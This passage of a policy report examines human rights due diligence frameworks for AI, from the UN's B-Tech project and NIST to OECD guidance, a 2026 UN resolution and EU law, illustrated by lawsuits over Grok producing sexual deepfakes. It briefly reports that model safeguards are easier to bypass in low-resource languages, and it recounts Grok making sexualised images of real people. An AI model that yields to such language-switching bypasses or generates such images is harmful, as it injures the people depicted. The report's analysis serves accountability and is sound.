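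As a remedy, the teenagers need the companies to remove the images and help find copies. They may also be owed compensation, an apology and some guarantee that this will not happen again. If xAI contributed to the harm, it should provide or help provide these remedies alongside the app maker. If it was only directly linked to the harm, it has no such obligation, and the victims depend on an app maker that may have little money or be hard to find.

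In practice they have to go to court, because B-Tech does not handle complaints. That route is slow, perhaps partly because the plaintiffs, judging by the wording of their court complaint, do not seem to know exactly how the app obtained access to Grok. Participants at the January 2026 roundtable said that victims of digital harms often struggle to identify who is responsible, and that judges may lack the technical knowledge to assess complex systems. Victims would find it easier to identify who is responsible if developers publicly reported who licenses their models.

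Courts may also be able to order companies to prevent harm. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato wants an order compelling xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok after it made sexualised images of her. In the language of the UN Guiding Principles, she is asking for a guarantee of non-repetition. Such an order could help other potential victims more than compensation would.

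### Guidance for lawmakers and investors

The example depends heavily on what governments require and what investors tolerate, and B-Tech has addressed both. OHCHR presented a report on technology companies and AI to the Human Rights Council in 2025. According to *United Nations*, a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the report recommends that states require human rights due diligence throughout the life of an AI system and ensure that victims have effective remedies. It also recommends that companies set up complaint channels, consult affected people and be open about their risks, and that investors favour companies that respect human rights. The report also draws attention to the often exploitative conditions of the workers who prepare data for AI.

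Most of this applies the existing three pillars to AI, but some critics wanted OHCHR to look beyond the conduct of individual companies. At an expert consultation in November 2024, Frederike Kaltheuner of the AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation, warned that inequality and environmental harm could get worse unless someone addressed the structural problems in how AI is developed and deployed. Due diligence can help a company make its own image generator safer, but it is not well suited to structural problems such as the concentration of the industry.

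B-Tech's tool for lawmakers is the UNGPs Compass (UNGPs stands for the UN Guiding Principles). The UN Forum on Business and Human Rights (2022) announced that B-Tech was developing it as a way to check whether a proposed law or incentive fits the UN Guiding Principles. Ebert (2024), in *Fostering Business Respect for Human Rights in AI Governance and Beyond*, did the preparatory research. The finished guide, summarised in OHCHR B-Tech's *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation*, has four stages, which a lawmaker concerned about sexual deepfakes might follow like this:

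1. Define the problem and the objective. The lawmaker talks to victims and experts and finds that the images often come from small apps that run on other companies' models.
2. Look for gaps in existing law. A criminal law may punish people who share such images but not those who make them, or the police may rarely enforce it.
3. Choose a smart mix of measures. The lawmaker could require due diligence from model developers, make app makers liable for foreseeable abuse, and support a technical standard for detecting copies.
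4. Design oversight. Someone needs the power and the expertise to check what companies report.

The Compass asks lawmakers to treat companies differently depending on whether they cause, contribute to or are directly linked to a harm, and to prioritize the most severe risks. A law written this way would have to settle when a developer contributes to what somebody does with its model, a question the Tennessee case leaves open.

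The work on investors is less advanced. In November 2025 B-Tech and the Project Liberty Institute (2025), a non-profit that promotes people's control over their data, published a paper on how investors in AI could use their leverage. They planned to hold four regional consultations and then produce practical guidance. By April 2026 they had met investors and others in New York, São Paulo, Seoul and Tokyo, but the guidance was still in development, according to Swissnex's *Beyond Algorithms and Capital* (2026).

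One of B-Tech's arguments to investors is that risks to human rights can become financial risks. This argument is stronger when a harm leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers than when the harmful feature makes money, as the Tennessee lawsuit alleges Grok's does. Participants in Tokyo also pointed out that smaller investors struggle to make an impact.

### The product-level guide

B-Tech's 2023 papers on generative AI focus mainly on the developers of foundation models. On 8 July 2026, at a meeting in Geneva, B-Tech and BSR started a project on products that companies make by customising or fine-tuning someone else's model, such as an image app. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), the project will produce due diligence tools for product teams and help civil society groups take part while products are still being designed. B-Tech and BSR plan to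 release the main guide in early 2027.

Speakers at the launch complained that due diligence often ends before a product reaches the people it may harm. According to Research ICT Africa, a policy institute whose director Pria Chetty spoke there, the panel thought that companies generally design AI products outside African, Asian and Latin American countries and without regard to those countries' laws, data and labour markets. In the panel's view, companies complete due diligence as a compliance exercise before the products arrive there. Chetty argued that a product may meet every legal requirement in its home country and still fail the people who use it elsewhere.

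Language is one way this can happen. At another session in Geneva that day, speakers said that users can get around a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data. An image app that refuses a request in English might grant it in a less widely used language, and a company that had tested only in English would not know. The complaint also fits Facebook's late assessment in Myanmar. Companies that skip a fresh assessment before entering a new market fall short of existing UN guidance.

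Chetty proposed writing human rights requirements into the technical specifications that product teams already use, so that the requirements stay with the product. She also wanted local regulators to do more. For example, data protection authorities could set clear limits on what data companies collect and give communities practical ways to withdraw consent.

Local companies may find all this hard to carry out. Participants at a session on Asian start-ups noted that small firms often depend on large technology companies for models, computing power and data, and have little money or expertise for due diligence. These firms still have the same responsibility as large companies. Participants encouraged the large companies to share testing tools and expertise with small firms.

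The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's representative on the launch panel took a different view, saying that companies already have the due diligence framework they need and that the problem is consistent implementation and enforcement. B-Tech's guide may help companies implement the framework, but only governments can enforce it.

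## What have governments and companies done with these frameworks?

Many official documents on AI now mention human rights, but this is weak evidence that Latonero or B-Tech influenced them, because they may have drawn on the same sources, such as the Universal Declaration and the UN Guiding Principles. A citation is stronger evidence, because it shows that the writers at least knew the work. It is also some evidence of influence when a person who has argued for an idea joins an institution that writes rules, although that person may have little say there.

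Several later documents cite B-Tech. The evidence for Latonero's influence is mostly his own career.

### Latonero's later career

Latonero has worked for several of the institutions his report addressed. He spent nearly four years advising OHCHR on the risks of tech companies' business models, according to Potomac Officers Club's *NIST Hires Mark Latonero as Senior Adviser for AI, International Cooperation*, a trade press article that draws on his LinkedIn profile. As a senior consultant in the UN Secretary-General's office, he also helped develop policies on human rights due diligence for the UN's own use of digital technology. The Secretary-General later issued guidance on that subject. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, lists the guidance among its sources in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025). This is the best evidence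 that Latonero carried his approach into an institution, but it rests on his own account and does not show which parts of the guidance, if any, are his.

He then joined the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as an adviser on AI and international cooperation. NIST was drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. He was listed as a speaker at a NIST workshop on the draft, on a panel about how the framework fits with other approaches to AI risk. When NIST launched the framework in January 2023, a White House speech described him as a former member of the team behind it. By then he was on loan to the White House as deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office.

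Latonero worked on NIST's AI framework, but that does not show he shaped its treatment of human rights. In July 2024 the State Department wrote that AI frameworks had made little use of the work of specialists in human rights due diligence, and it made no exception for NIST's.

### The State Department's profile

The State Department tried to close this gap itself. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had directed it to develop guidance on human rights risks. While the department was developing the guidance, Castro urged it in *State Department Risks Overlooking Potential of AI For Human Rights* to also stress the risk of failing to use AI. On 25 July 2024, the department published its non-binding *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

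The department's reasons for using human rights are that they are universal, that they concern both governments and companies, and that many of AI's risks are risks to rights. Latonero made much the same case six years earlier, but the profile does not cite his report. It does cite B-Tech's taxonomy of risks, and its advice on consulting affected people and buying from outside vendors cites B-Tech's main paper on generative AI.

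The profile attaches human rights tasks to the four functions of the NIST framework. Suppose a welfare agency is thinking of buying software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud:

1. **Govern.** The agency publishes a policy on AI and human rights, trains its staff, and decides in advance how it would retire the software if people reported unacceptable harm.
2. **Map.** It consults claimants and works out what could go wrong. It also has to show that the software would do the job better than alternatives that pose less risk to rights, including ones without AI.
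3. **Measure.** It chooses indicators, such as how often the software wrongly flags people from different ethnic groups. Independent assessors, or staff who did not build the software, help apply them regularly.
4. **Manage.** It decides which risks to deal with first, tells affected communities about errors, and opens an office where people can seek redress.

Some of this is stricter than ordinary risk management, especially the requirement to consider doing without AI. But the profile weakens the UN Guiding Principles. The department tells organisations to rank risks by likelihood and available resources as well as impact, and to weigh benefits to people against harms. Under the principles, severity comes first, and good done in one place does not make up for harm in another. The welfare agency might therefore decide that quicker payments for most claimants justify a small number of wrongful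 refusals. The profile limits this by ruling out "undue" risks to human rights, but leaves the agency to decide which risks are undue.

The profile also concentrates on five rights: privacy, equal protection, free expression, peaceful assembly, and association. It describes these as illustrations only, and its examples of harm include the denial of welfare. But the list, like Latonero's five areas, includes no social or economic rights.

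In January 2025 NIST's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), still directed readers to the profile. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January, his first day back in office. By September the profile was on the U.S. Department of State's archive site, under a notice that the department does not update the content there. The archive covers material from the whole previous administration, so the move does not show that anyone objected to the profile in particular. Organisations can still use the profile, though the U.S. government no longer promotes it.

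### New guidance from the UN and the OECD

The 2025 report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights covers governments and companies that buy AI but do not develop it. It draws on more than 75 written submissions and concentrates on systems built for specific tasks, such as a welfare agency's software. The report lists B-Tech among its sources and refers readers to B-Tech for the responsibilities of technology companies. The Working Group has clearly used B-Tech's work, though both are part of the UN.

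The Working Group also reports that there are more than 1,000 AI-related standards and more than 50 governance initiatives based on ethics, responsibility or safety. Latonero had hoped that human rights would give people working on AI a common standard, but so far they seem to be one standard among many.

On 19 February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its own due diligence guidance for AI. The OECD asks companies to follow six steps, ending with remedy, that closely match the due diligence cycle in the UN Guiding Principles.

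The OECD guidance is voluntary and is written for three groups: suppliers of what goes into AI systems, companies that develop or operate the systems, and companies that use them. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* explains that each step opens with a table of matching provisions in other frameworks. A company working on its policies can see, for instance, that the EU's AI Act covers similar ground in its articles on risk management and quality management. These tables should save companies from doing the same work twice. The OECD says that companies that properly follow existing AI risk frameworks already meet many of its expectations, but that those frameworks cover consultation and remedy less fully.

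Trade unions and campaigners welcomed the guidance but thought it too general. The trade union committee that advises the OECD called it "risk-agnostic" because it tells companies how to look for harms without making recommendations about particular ones, such as violations of labour rights. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, makes a similar complaint about human and environmental risks in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, but still considers the guidance useful. According to Petterson, OECD Watch also regretted that the guidance does not mention repressive governments' use of AI. A company that knows about B-Tech's taxonomy, which lists harms by the right they affect, could use it to fill part of the gap.

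### When a state should not use AI

In a report of 18 June 2026, OHCHR turned to states' own obligations, which it thought had received too little attention, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. States use AI in policing, border control, welfare and war, where a mistake can deprive someone of their income, liberty or life.

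OHCHR recommends that a state assess how a system affects human rights throughout the system's life, and involve the people affected. The assessment should look for harms that build up across a group as well as harms to individuals. For example, each person the welfare agency's software wrongly flags may lose only a week's payment, but if most of them live in the same few neighbourhoods, the software may be discriminating.

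OHCHR says a state should not deploy a system if it cannot effectively reduce the risks, and in some cases should prohibit that use altogether. This applies the precautionary principle, under which a state should avoid a serious danger even when the evidence is incomplete. For example, a police force that could not control a facial recognition system's false matches would have to do without the system, however useful it was otherwise.

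The same government that wants the system also judges whether its risks are manageable, but several of OHCHR's other recommendations would make this judgement easier to challenge. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, they include public registers of the AI systems that governments use, published impact assessments, independent oversight bodies, and a right to contest a decision and have a human review it. OHCHR also wants states to remove excessive trade secret claims that keep people from getting justice. It recommends putting safeguards in the contract when a state buys AI from a company, because procurement rules often lack binding human rights standards. It also wants regulators to be able to order independent audits of high-risk systems.

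### Resolution 63/15

On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. The Council had passed broader resolutions on digital technology in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored the new resolution, and it passed without a vote, the legal scholar Yuval Shany reports in *Towards a global AI human rights law?* (Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI). Bangladesh led the effort with other countries of the global South, according to Velez's *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (2026).

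The resolution has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs. In the preamble, the Council refers to the two covenants and the UN Guiding Principles and lists possible benefits of AI for health, education and research. It also lists dangers, including those to privacy, free expression, political participation, labour standards, the environment and smaller languages. The Council calls for states and businesses to carry out due diligence and impact assessments, and for developing countries to have more access to technology and more say in decisions about AI.

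In the operative part, the Council reaffirms that international law applies to AI from design to use. It asks states to consider human rights when they write their own rules and to deal with the harm AI systems cause. La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), a Swiss news report, adds that a human must oversee any decision involving AI. The Council will hold a discussion on AI in June 2027, and OHCHR must report back in a year.

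UN member states already agreed on much of this. In March 2024, all 193 had called for an end to AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The sponsors of Resolution 63/15 put more emphasis on inequality between countries and insisted, as Velez notes, that a few actors should not hold all the technical capacity. Such concentration is one of the structural problems that due diligence by individual companies does not address.

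Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it "falls short in several ways". In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups regret that the Council did not deal adequately with AI-enabled surveillance or with freedom of assembly and association. They also wanted stronger language on groups that already face discrimination. These omissions are serious because surveillance is one of the main ways governments can use AI to violate rights. The sponsors needed wording that no state would oppose, and governments that rely on surveillance have a reason to resist stronger language.

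### Binding law

The Working Group observed in 2025 that governments were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding rules. Three European laws come closest to requiring human rights due diligence for AI, but each has large gaps.

| Law | Who has to act | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act (EU) | Some public and private organisations that use high-risk AI must assess its impact on fundamental rights. | The assessment is the job of the organisation using the system, not its developer. |
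| Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (EU) | Very large companies must carry out due diligence. | It does not cover what customers do with a product. |
| Framework Convention on AI (Council of Europe) | States that join must keep public bodies' use of AI consistent with human rights. | Each state decides how far to apply it to private companies, and national security is exempt. |

The AI Act's impact assessment looks most like what Latonero recommended. Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must carry one out before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must do the same. They all have to describe who may be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a regulator.

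The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027. Placing the duty on users differs from B-Tech's approach, which treats due diligence by developers of foundation models as an important basis for everyone else's. A welfare agency can assess how software affects its claimants, but it may know little about the model inside. The Working Group also faults the Act for its broad exceptions for some high-risk sectors and for letting European companies export systems that the EU has banned.

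The due diligence directive is further from taking effect, since member states have until July 2028 to write it into national law. Once a company has made a product, its duties under the directive cover only distribution, transport and storage, not how customers use the product. The directive could therefore help the workers who label a developer's training data, but it would do little for the Tennessee teenagers whose photographs a man turned into sexual images.

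The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. Its exemption for national security and defence covers some of the uses that OHCHR most wants limited.

### What companies have done

Microsoft, Google and Meta all have public human rights policies that refer to the UN Guiding Principles. In 2023, Anthropic published the principles it used to train its Claude models and said it had based some of them on the Universal Declaration. Training on such principles may make a chatbot's answers more respectful of rights, but it does not replace due diligence, which also has to cover people who never use the chatbot, such as data workers and people targeted by abusive users.

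A policy commitment is only the first step under the UN Guiding Principles, and impact assessments are more informative. The best-known assessments have narrow subjects. BSR studied Facebook in a single country, and Foley Hoag studied how US police use Microsoft's products. Neither examined a foundation model on which thousands of other products depend.

Companies that only use AI are probably further behind. The Working Group found that many of them had barely begun to understand what AI means for human rights, although its use is already widespread. Petterson cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which almost nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. Of those, 17% reported staff cuts in risk, legal and compliance departments, and 26% expected cuts in the following year. Petterson concludes that companies are handing remedy work to AI while cutting the people who do it,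 but the survey doesn't show this, because these departments do many other things. Still, human rights due diligence needs people with time to consult those affected, so cuts in these departments are unlikely to help.

### Do voluntary standards change anything?

Critics argue that voluntary standards let companies look responsible without changing much, and a good deal of evidence supports them. Facebook's managers had years of warnings from Myanmar, and explicit images were still on Grok months after the promise of "zero tolerance". The State Department's profile shows another weakness of voluntary guidance, that a government can stop promoting it without repealing anything.

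Supporters of the UN Guiding Principles reply that voluntary standards supply the content of later laws. The National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025) notes that lawmakers are increasingly incorporating the Principles into due diligence and technology laws. The law firm Freshfields lists the AI Act, the EU directive and national supply chain laws as sources of binding due diligence duties that apply to some AI risks. The reply is convincing about the EU directive, whose central duty is human rights due diligence. Legislatures can use an agreed method instead of inventing one, and companies that already follow it have less reason to resist the law.

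But the directive came more than a decade after the UN Guiding Principles, and lawmakers narrowed it before any company had to comply. The possibility that a standard may one day become law does not help people harmed in the meantime. Turning a standard into law also depends on a legislature wanting to act, so it offers little to people whose own government is using AI against them.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has begun to ask for more than due diligence. In a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, he warned that there are hardly any limits on the power a few men have over AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He called on states to agree on red lines, or limits that nobody may cross. He also wants independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief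 pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). His warning in Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026) goes well beyond the harms in B-Tech's 2023 taxonomy.

Türk heads the office that runs B-Tech, so his demands matter for how the project develops. Under due diligence, a company studies its own risks and decides what to do about them. With red lines, states would make some of those decisions in advance, and with independent verification, outsiders would check whether the company had complied. Both fit the "smart mix" of measures in the UN Guiding Principles, which includes mandatory ones. But verifiers would need access to models, records and staff that companies now control, and B-Tech has no power to make companies grant it.
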